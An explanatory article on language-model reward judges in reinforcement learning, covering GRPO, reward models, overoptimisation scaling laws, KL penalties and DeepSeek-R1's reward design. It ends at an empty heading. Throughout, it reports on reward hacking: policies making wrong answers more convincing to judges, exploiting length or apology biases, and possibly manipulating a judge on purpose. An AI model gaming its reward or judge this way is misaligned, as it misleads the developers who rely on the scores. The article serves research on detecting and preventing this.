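# Language models as reward judges in reinforcement learning: how long training runs exploit them and what developers do about it

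## Rewards, reward models and language-model judges

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs and receives a number for each, called the reward, and training adjusts the model to earn higher rewards. Developers apply it to large language models that have already learned to predict text, and have used it to teach them to summarise, to answer helpfully and, more recently, to reason at length about mathematics and code. For some tasks, such as arithmetic, a short program can compute the reward by checking the model's answer against an answer key. No such program exists for much of what people ask of a language model, such as writing an essay or explaining a diagnosis, so developers use a second neural network to score the outputs. Training then pushes the first model towards whatever the second one scores highly, whether or not it is good work.

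The model being trained is called the policy. A reward is rule-based if a program computes it and model-based if it comes from a neural network of any kind.

### One training step

Each training step begins with a batch of prompts. The policy writes several outputs for each prompt, which differ because it picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a set of probabilities. A program or a second model scores every output. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, to make text like the high-scoring outputs more likely and text like the low-scoring ones less likely. The next step starts from the updated policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its first well-known reasoning models, describes training in which each step used 32 questions with 16 outputs each. One of the models,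 R1-Zero, was trained for 10,400 steps, which comes to more than five million scored outputs and gives any flaw in the scoring many chances to appear.

A raw score is a poor guide to what the policy should do more of. If a question is so easy that every output earns full marks, full marks carry no information. The algorithm therefore needs a baseline, an idea of what score to expect. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, that learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped this network and took the average score of the outputs to the same prompt instead. The result is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek and many others still use. It turns each score into an advantage:

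advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four outputs score 2, 1, 1 and 0. Their mean is 1, so they differ from it by 1, 0, 0 and −1. The squares of these differences average 0.5, so the population standard deviation is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The algorithm makes the best output more likely and the worst less likely, while the two middle outputs don't push the model in either direction.

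Advantages depend only on how scores compare within the group. Scores of 102, 101, 101 and 100 give almost exactly the same four advantages as 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0. A scorer that overrates every output equally therefore does no harm. But if nothing else separates the outputs in a group, a tiny, groundless preference for one of them has as much effect as a large, well-founded one.

GRPO gives every token of an output the same advantage, regardless of which parts made the output succeed. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that when an output succeeds through one correct step in the middle, GRPO reinforces the preamble and filler just as strongly as that step. Over many outputs this mostly averages out, because the same filler also appears in failures, but not when the scorer itself favors the filler. If outputs that open with a confident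 phrase score slightly higher on average, each training step slightly reinforces the phrase, whether or not it has anything to do with the answer.

### Three sources of the score

The simplest scorer is a program. For mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 had to put its final answer in a marked box, where a program could compare it with the known result. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against a set of test cases. Another program rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between the right tags. None of these checks measured the quality of the reasoning.

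A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. It is usually trained on comparisons. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers hired people to pick the better of two summaries of the same Reddit post. The researchers then took a language model, added a final layer that outputs one number, and trained it to give the preferred summary the higher number. A rule called the Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between the two numbers into the probability that a person would prefer the first summary. A difference of 0 means 50%, and a difference of 1 means about 73%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the person chose the summary that scored 1 higher, the loss is 0.31. If they chose the other, the loss is 1.31 and the correction to the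 network is larger. After training on tens of thousands of such comparisons, the network can score summaries that nobody has rated.

Such a network is limited by its data. The hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so the network had no fully consistent standard to learn. It also favoured length more than people did. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, people recognised the improvement in 76.4% of cases, but the largest reward model tested this way did so in only 62.6%. Developers often have a language model supply the comparisons instead of people, and some reward models learn from labels on single responses, such as "safe" and "unsafe", rather than from pairs.

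An LLM judge is a language model that grades a response in writing and ends with a verdict or a score. It can be an ordinary chat model with suitable instructions. A judge trained for the job that writes out its evaluation before scoring is called a generative reward model, and a judge that works through a chain of reasoning before scoring is called a reasoning judge. For open-ended tasks, the instructions often include a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to turn a rubric into a reward. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if it describes something the response should not do. The judge answers yes or no for each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the weights that got a yes, divided by the sum of all the positive weights. For example, a rubric for a medical question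 might give 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for asking about other medicines and −4 for naming a dose without a warning. A response that advises urgent care but also names a dose without a warning earns (5 − 4) ÷ 8, or 0.125. Without the dose, it would have earned 0.625.

How accurately a language model judges answers depends a good deal on whether it has a reference answer. With one, the task is to decide whether two answers are equivalent, and strong models do this well. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) collected 168 cases in which a widely used matching program and OpenAI's model o3 disagreed about whether an answer was equivalent to the reference. Human labels matched o3's verdict in 94.05% of them. The sample included only these disputed cases, on answers such as matrices and piecewise functions, which are hard for a matching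 program. References also help when there is no single right answer. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), eleven judges were on average 6.8 percentage points more accurate when given a good response from a stronger model for comparison.

Without a reference, the judge has to determine on its own whether an answer is correct, and it may instead assess whether the answer looks correct. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found that a judge shown a proposed answer accepted 71.9% of a set of wrong answers, despite instructions to recompute the problem. The figure fell to 1.2% when the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one.

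### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting flaws in how it is computed, without doing better at the intended task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, higher scores tend to go with better work. Later, the policy produces text unlike anything in the scorer's training data, and higher scores may no longer go with better work.

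In Zhou's main experiment, a small Qwen3 model answered grade-school mathematics problems in a format that left no room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The same model judged the answers without a reference, and training favoured the answers it accepted. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 as the policy's wrong answers became more convincing, while the share of correct answers, measured by a check hidden from both training and judge, stayed near 0.20. In a control run that rewarded exact matches with the right answer, the judge's pass rate did not drift away from true accuracy, which rose by about three points. The inflation therefore came from the judge and not from the training method (a relative of reinforcement learning that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, not GRPO). The suppressed reasoning limits how far one should generalise from this result. When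 the model could reason before answering, it was right about 84% of the time to begin with, and the gap between judged and true accuracy was only 0.09 because there were few wrong answers for the judge to accept.

Like most experiments in this area, Zhou's distinguishes between a training score and a gold score. The policy learns to raise the training score, which here is the judge's verdict. The gold score is more trusted and is used only as a check, never in training. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the training score still rises while true quality falls. OpenAI's researchers observed this in 2020. Light training against their reward model improved the summaries, but under heavy training the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with what people preferred.

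Their remedy, which became standard, was the KL penalty. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the policy from before training, called the reference model, and compares the probabilities that the two assign to each output. When the policy favours a piece of text far more than the reference model does, the algorithm reduces the reward. The reduction is based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the reference model, and a coefficient sets how heavily it counts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two purposes for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to the sort that the reward model saw in its own training, where its scores can be trusted to some extent. The penalty cannot distinguish good changes from bad ones, so it also reduces the reward when the policy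 has found a better way of solving problems.

Perhaps for that reason, recent runs use little or no penalty. GRPO puts the penalty in the training loss rather than in the reward, with a coefficient of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*. For R1, DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the policy moved but not how far it could eventually go. Plesner and colleagues trained with no effective penalty, and Aggarwal and colleagues set the coefficient to zero for one of their models. In runs like these, developers have to protect against a flawed scorer mainly by improving the scorer or by stopping training in time.

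### The dispute over model-based rewards

The simplest argument for model-based rewards is that they let developers apply reinforcement learning to open-ended domains such as medicine. Exact checks do not exist for these domains, as *Judging the Judges* (2026) notes, so a developer who relies only on exact checks has to leave those domains out.

Even in mathematics, programs that check answers make mistakes that a language model can correct. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three common matching programs. When these accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time, but on average they rejected 14% of the correct answers. A program may fail to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours", or 90° with 0.5π. The problem grew with stronger policies and more varied questions, and on general science questions the programs rejected more than 40% of correct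 answers. Under GRPO, a correct output that is rejected gets a negative advantage whenever others in its group pass, so training pushes the policy away from it. Huang and colleagues then used a small language model to recheck only the answers that the program had rejected. The policy trained this way averaged 57.3% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the program alone.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that answer-matching programs mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while LLM judges, like test suites for code, tend to accept wrong ones. On one mathematics benchmark, a matching program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An LLM judge on the same benchmark accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and also rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so using an LLM judge doesn't always reduce the number of correct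 answers rejected. The review's central finding is that the rate of errors matters less than whether the policy can learn to cause them. Random errors mostly slow learning down. But GRPO reinforces whatever the scorer accepts, so if wrong answers reliably pass because of a feature the policy can reproduce, training makes that feature more common.

The way the advantage is calculated makes this worse. An output that fools the judge is reinforced most strongly while the trick it uses is still rare, which is also when a developer skimming samples is least likely to find it. If a yes-or-no judge accepts one of sixteen outputs, all of them wrong, that output receives an advantage of about 3.9 and the other fifteen receive −0.26 each. If the judge accepts eight, each of the eight receives an advantage of only 1.

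However, an imperfect judge is often good enough. Plesner and colleagues trained policies on medical, legal and financial tasks and found that inexpensive judges frequently worked about as well as expensive ones, though very weak judges could leave a policy worse than before training. Stronger language models gave the final grades, and they may miss some of the same errors as the cheaper judges.

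As the policy changes, an old reward model may no longer be able to supervise it, and *DeepSeekMath* describes retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, mixed with 10% of older data. An LLM judge takes extra compute because another model has to run on every output, and *JURY-RL* (2026) lists the judge's sensitivity to the wording of its instructions as another drawback. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for R1's reasoning tasks, citing reward hacking and the burden of retraining, but later used a generative reward model that grades against rubrics for the hard-to-verify tasks in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

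## OpenAI's 2022 experiments: how a learned score parts from the real one

OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project had already optimised policies against a reward model well past the point where it was useful. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers trained several policies against one reward model, with KL penalties ranging from strong to weak, and labellers compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. At a KL divergence of about 250, the policy summarised a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of unrelated posts, about a broken fridge or a roommate's rent, contained the same stock phrase, "negatively effecting", and ended with pleas such as "pls halp". Readers could still tell roughly what each post was about.

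A separate test suggests where the pleas came from. The researchers took posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people were not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end of each human-written summary. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) preferred the version with the question in 65.7% of cases, while one with 6.7 billion preferred it in 25.5%. The bad summaries came from training against a reward model of the smaller size. If that model had the same bias, training turned its mild preference into a fixed habit in the model writing the summaries.

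Simple programs can fail in the same way. When the researchers selected summaries by ROUGE, a program that measures word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than with their reward models.

### A model in place of the human judges

Human judgments are expensive, and plotting a precise curve of true quality takes a great many of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges. They treated its score as the true quality, so they could score as many outputs as they liked. Most later experiments on overoptimisation have borrowed this gold-score method.

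The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the researchers recorded the response that the gold model scored higher as the preferred one, which gave them 100,000 comparisons. They set aside a tenth for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against one of these smaller models and also scored its responses with the gold model. To make the scores comparable, they shifted both models' scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

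The researchers optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, with the KL penalty switched off in all but one experiment. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The policy generates n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest training score. This also moves the outputs away from what the policy would normally write, by a KL divergence of exactly log n − (n − 1)/n (logarithms in this section are natural). The divergence is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 responses and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

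### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change to a policy, so its square root behaves more like a distance. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

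The coefficients α and β are positive, depend on the reward model, and must be estimated from data separately for each method. In both formulas, the gold score first rises with d and then falls, because the term with β eventually outweighs α. The researchers found the formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

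For reinforcement learning, the peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. The slope is α − β log d − β. Setting this to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak lies at

d = e^(α/β − 1)

At that point the bracket in the formula equals β, so the height of the peak is β times d. The gold score returns to zero when log d = α/β. For any coefficients, this distance is e (about 2.72) times the distance of the peak.

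With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, which do not come from the experiments, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when d = e^1.5 = 4.48, a KL divergence of about 20. By a KL divergence of 100, it has dropped to 0.79. It reaches zero at d = e^2.5 = 12.2, a KL divergence of about 148, where the policy is no better than before optimisation began, and beyond that point the policy is worse than it was at the start.

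In the runs without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d, on the horizontal axis, grew roughly in proportion to training time. A run whose gold score peaks at step 1,000 would therefore fall back to its starting score by about step 2,700. Meanwhile, the training score keeps rising roughly linearly with d, so a developer who watches only that score would not see the decline.

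To explain why the gold score falls rather than just levelling off, Gao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. The first is random noise. Suppose the training score is the gold score plus an independent random error, where the gold score and the error both follow bell curves and vary equally. An output with a training score 2 points above the mean will then, on average, have a gold score only 1 point above the mean, because high training scores partly reflect errors in the output's favor. Such noise makes the training score too optimistic, but it can't make the gold score fall, since a higher training score still means a better output on average.

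The real score falls only if there is a second kind of error, in which the reward model misjudges unfamiliar text. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may have learned that longer is always better. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the α term's shortfall to noise and most of the β term to unfamiliar text. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

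### What moves the peak

Larger reward models helped a lot. With the amount of data held constant, α in the reinforcement learning formula stayed about the same for all sizes, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Because the peak depends exponentially on α/β, small reductions in β have a large effect. In the illustrative example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raises its height from 1.79 to 3.09.

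Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, although the coefficients followed no clean pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold score, but training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the missing law for data. Their argument starts from the fact that the best of m random draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses, so it can't help anyone find a response much better than the best of 2M. The KL divergence K sets a similar limit of √(2K). The achievable gain therefore grows like the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller.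 To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score for their smallest reward model, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. (Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%.)

More data therefore helps slowly, because √(log M) rises by only about a quarter when M goes from 3,000 to 300,000. The law also suggests that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy rather than training one, so this rule still needs testing in reinforcement learning.

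In the 2022 experiments, policy size had surprisingly little effect on how the training score diverged from the gold score, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's flaws sooner. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between training score and gold score. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this finding covers only two policy sizes and lists a later, conflicting result beside it.

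*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports that later result. It covers methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Quality still rose and then fell, often within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. A policy with 1 billion parameters overoptimised almost at once, while one with 6.9 billion was less prone to it. This may not contradict the 2022 finding, because the policy in DPO is also the reward model. A larger policy therefore means a larger reward model, which had also helped in 2022.

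The result for the KL penalty fits common practice least well. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whether or not a penalty was used. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller distance, much as stopping early would. At the same distance, it raised the training score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues warned that the result might be sensitive to their training settings.

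Later experiments mostly agree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that a penalty alone prevented overoptimisation only with a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold score. Training five reward models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their data worked better. The policy received either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a deduction for disagreement, so a bad output could earn a high reward only if all five models overrated it. A penalty coefficient of 0.01 was then enough to prevent overoptimisation without noticeably reducing quality. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reused the gold-score method with LLM judges and left out the penalty because it did not improve the results.

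Another remedy is to retrain the reward model on the policy's latest outputs. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much this would help. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The k rounds together give

gold score = d(α − β log d + β log k)

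Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The formula can't hold for arbitrarily short rounds, because the gold score would then grow without limit.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on small open models. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. When the reward model was retrained between rounds, the score stayed positive, especially if each new reward model learned from the comparisons of all rounds so far. The gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Returning the policy to its original state before training it with the new reward model was the most reliable approach. Policies that continued from an overoptimised state often failed to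 recover, even with a better reward model.

### How far the results carry over

The gold model, which served as the true judge in these experiments, was a reward model with flaws. Gao and colleagues give an example from best-of-n sampling, using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and had a much higher training score but a gold score of −0.34, a drop typical of overoptimisation. The best of 30,000, however, described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts, and even those averages measure agreement with the gold model, not with people.

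Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a further source of overoptimisation, the gap between the gold model's labels and what people want. They also note that reward models tend to resemble one another. A small model trained on a large one's labels may share some of its errors, in which case the gold score would not reveal outputs that both models overrate, so the results may understate the problem. But the summarisation project had found the same rise and fall with human judges, so the general shape is not a product of the method.

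The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, unlike labels from people. Coste and colleagues repeated the experiments with open models and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Overoptimisation appeared with and without the flipped labels.

The general shape is better established than the exact formulas. For DPO and similar methods, Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted well when they replaced the gold score with the win rate judged by GPT-4. But a quadratic curve in d, the form used for best-of-n, fitted about as well. Neither the coefficients nor the KL divergence at the peak transfers between setups. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement, so a safe KL divergence for one method is a poor guide for another. A developer can't look up the point where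 a new run's real score will start to fall, and has to measure it with a more trusted score.

The reward models of 2022 gave a single number, whereas many recent runs use judges that write out a verdict. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) applied the gold-score method to such judges for creative writing. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to pick which of two Reddit stories had more votes. Smaller judges, some of which reasoned before giving a verdict, learned from the gold judge's verdicts. These judges then compared pairs of stories written by the policy, and the policy learned from their choices through a form of DPO that uses fresh outputs at every step.

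As in 2022, larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. But a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories was a poor predictor of its value in training. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did, yet the policy trained with a verdict-only judge reached the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, policies peaked at 961 with the verdict-only judge and 803 with the reasoning judge, on a scale based on the gold judge's comparisons. By the end of training, the policy trained with the reasoning judge had fallen to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose judge was an ordinary reasoning model with no training as a judge.

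This result weakens Gao and colleagues' 2022 conjecture that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimisation. They had found only weak evidence for it. Raychev and colleagues found that a lower error can go with a worse policy, at least when the judges are of different kinds. It is less clear that reasoning caused this, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, the gold judge gave verdicts without reasoning, and a limited check with another judge was inconclusive.

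The 2022 policies also wrote their responses directly, without a long reasoning trace, and there is less evidence on how the curves apply to policies that reason at length. *ARMOR* (2026) reports a related decline in a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained it until just before its performance on validation problems began to fall, then continued with KL penalties of various strengths. None kept training both stable and improving. The paper's explanation is that the model abandoned useful ways of reasoning as it concentrated on a few, which differs from the 2022 account of a reward model misjudging unfamiliar text.

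Gao and colleagues expected their formulas to fail for sufficiently capable policies. Their models exploited flaws found by trial and error and were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose. A policy that could infer what its judge rewards might find a flaw suddenly, and the gold score could then drop much faster than a smooth curve fitted to earlier training would predict.

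## DeepSeek-R1: programmed checks for reasoning, reward models for the last 400 steps

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights that scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. In the accompanying paper, DeepSeek wrote that it had not used neural reward models to train R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, because they may suffer from reward hacking. It did use them for R1, during the last 400 steps of training.

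DeepSeek published most of its information about the hacking later, in the DeepSeek-AI Team's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the peer-reviewed version that appeared in *Nature* in September. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes the paper as an update of the January preprint.

### How DeepSeek scored R1-Zero

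DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text. Each output earned an accuracy reward plus a format reward for placing the reasoning between the right tags. For mathematics problems, the accuracy reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training covered mathematics, code, multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles, all with answers a program could check.

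This choice of reward limited the problems DeepSeek could train the model on. *DeepSeek-R1* lists about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to check whether a proof is correct.

The format reward matters mainly at the start. Once every output in a group uses the tags properly, each gets the same bonus and the advantage calculation cancels it. After that, outputs score differently only if some answers are correct and others aren't. A confident tone or extra length raises the score only if it helps the model reach the right answer. The reward also doesn't favour readable reasoning, and R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages.

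Training lasted 10,400 steps. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, the share of correct attempts rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to the January version. The *Nature* version gives 77.9% for the finished model. On the hardest of five levels in MATH, a collection of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

Some of the model's habits developed late in the run. DeepSeek counted how often the word "wait" appeared in the outputs, because it often signals that the model is rechecking its work. The word was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. If the score had become unreliable after several hundred steps, DeepSeek would have had to end the run long before this increase.

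Besides R1-Zero, DeepSeek did long runs with programmed rewards on two Qwen models, training one with 32 billion parameters for more than 10,000 steps and one with 7 billion for about 10,000. The smaller model scored 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 4.6% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model. The AIME problems were newer than the model DeepSeek started from. These results show that long training against programmed rewards produced large gains on problems outside the training set, though they don't rule out flaws in the rewards.

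### Why not a neural reward model?

*DeepSeek-R1* says R1-Zero was trained without neural reward models because they may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes additional resources and complicates the whole pipeline.

The reasons are connected, because the usual remedy for hacking is to retrain the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, and a run of 10,400 steps might require repeated retraining. Even without retraining, a reward model in DeepSeek's set-up has to be loaded into GPU memory at every step, whereas the programs that check answers need no GPU memory and can run while the policy is still generating other outputs.

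DeepSeek says its researchers found a risk of hacking with neural reward models, but it has published no run in which such a model scored mathematics or code for R1-Zero. A direct comparison would have trained two copies of the same base model on the same problems, one with an answer-matching program and one with a reward model, and tested both against the reference answers. Without that comparison, the case for using programmed checks relies on DeepSeek's undocumented experience, earlier research such as OpenAI's 2022 experiments, and R1-Zero's good results. Zhou's later, much smaller experiment with a judge that saw no reference answers also supports the decision.

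The January version goes further and discusses process reward models in a passage on failed attempts. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning rather than the whole response, so it can in principle reward a good step in a failed solution or penalise a bad step in a successful one. GRPO with a single score per output cannot do either, which makes process reward models attractive for long reasoning traces.

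DeepSeek had three objections. Defining what counts as one step in general reasoning is hard. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too slow to collect in large numbers. Finally, DeepSeek wrote that using a neural network to do the scoring "inevitably leads to reward hacking", which brings the same burden of retraining as before.

The objection about correctness becomes more serious as reasoning gets longer. A model that checks its own work may write a wrong step and correct it several paragraphs later, and it is unclear whether a process reward model should penalise that step. If it penalises all such steps, the policy may learn to avoid risky first attempts that would have led to a correct answer. DeepSeek makes a similar point about PPO, whose extra network has to predict the final reward from an unfinished output even though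 the model may still revise or contradict what it has written.

DeepSeek words its claim about hacking much more strongly here than for R1-Zero, where it wrote only that hacking "may" occur. It supports the claim by citing Gao and colleagues, whose reward models gave one score to a whole response and whose policies answered without long reasoning. Their results make hacking a reasonable worry, but they don't show that it is inevitable when a network scores individual steps. Step-level scores may well be easier to exploit, for instance if a policy can collect credit for many easy, correct steps that don't advance the solution, but DeepSeek reports no example of this.

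DeepSeek rejected process reward models only for training. Its researchers wrote that these models work well for picking the best of several finished responses and for guiding a search. Neither use changes the policy's weights, so the policy can't learn to exploit the score. The researchers added that their failures did not mean the method could never produce a good reasoning model, and *DeepSeekMath* had used process-based rewards a year earlier.

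### Where neural networks still did the scoring

R1-Zero was an experiment, and its traces were too untidy for a product. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable reasoning traces.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with programmed rewards as for R1-Zero. It added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning trace that were in the intended language.
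3. It sampled new outputs from the resulting model, kept the correct and readable ones, combined them with examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole collection of about 800,000 examples.
4. It ran a second stage of reinforcement learning, on both reasoning tasks and general requests.

In the third stage, DeepSeek wanted to include reasoning problems whose answers a program could not check, so it used DeepSeek-V3, its general chat model, to judge the answers. The model received the question, the reference answer and the new answer, then wrote an analysis followed by a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". DeepSeek calls this a generative reward model, though it was a chat model with instructions rather than a network trained for judging.

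Such a judge has fewer chances to do damage than one that supplies rewards at every training step. It filters a fixed batch of outputs once, and the policy trains on those that pass. The policy learns from any wrong answers that get through, but it doesn't then generate a new batch that exploits the same weakness for the same judge to score. In reinforcement learning, that cycle repeats thousands of times.

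Language models also helped to build some of the programmed checks. While preparing its fine-tuning data, DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from the contest site Codeforces and 2,504 from a similar site, AtCoder. Neither site publishes its original test cases, so an older DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate new ones. DeepSeek used known correct solutions to discard invalid tests, then selected tests that exposed known wrong solutions. The older model's mistakes could still leave gaps in the tests, but a policy could not use persuasive text to get its code past them.

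In the fourth stage, programs continued to score mathematics, code and logic. DeepSeek used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness only on general requests, where it had no programmed alternative.

The supplement to the *Nature* version reports that rule-based rewards were robust against hacking, as were language models that compared an answer with a known correct one. The language models worked best when the correct answer was a phrase or a single sentence, and the method did not extend well to open-ended work such as long-form writing. On this account, a neural network is an acceptable scorer if it has a short reference answer to compare with. Judges with and without references also differ in accuracy far more than one would expect if neural scoring itself were the problem.

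DeepSeek relied heavily on the third-stage examples for writing and open-ended questions. Its researchers argued that reinforcement learning alone could lead to reward hacking when a reliable reward is hard to define, while training on examples alone could keep a model from discovering better ways to reason. Emma Jordan, a reinforcement learning researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, makes a similar distinction in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. She says human preferences are subjective and so make an imperfect target for reward-based training, whereas answers to mathematics and code problems can be verified.

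### The 400-step limit

The second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek trained only on reasoning tasks for the first 1,300, then added general requests, scored by reward models, for the last 400. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that more steps with preference-based rewards might lead to reward hacking.

These 400 steps are a small part of the training. If each step produced 512 outputs, as in R1-Zero's training, the policy wrote about 205,000 outputs while the reward models were in use, compared with more than five million in R1-Zero's run. Some of the 205,000 were answers to reasoning tasks, which the reward models did not score.

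Limiting the number of steps is a form of early stopping, which should help if quality peaks and then falls, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The order of the phases also matters, because if the reward models had been used from the start of the stage, the policy would have had 1,700 steps to exploit their flaws.

DeepSeek does not say how it chose 400 steps. It may have stopped when a test score began to fall, or picked a round number that looked safe. Either way, the figure is of little use to other developers, because the point at which performance peaks varies between set-ups.

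### One plot of reward against coding ability

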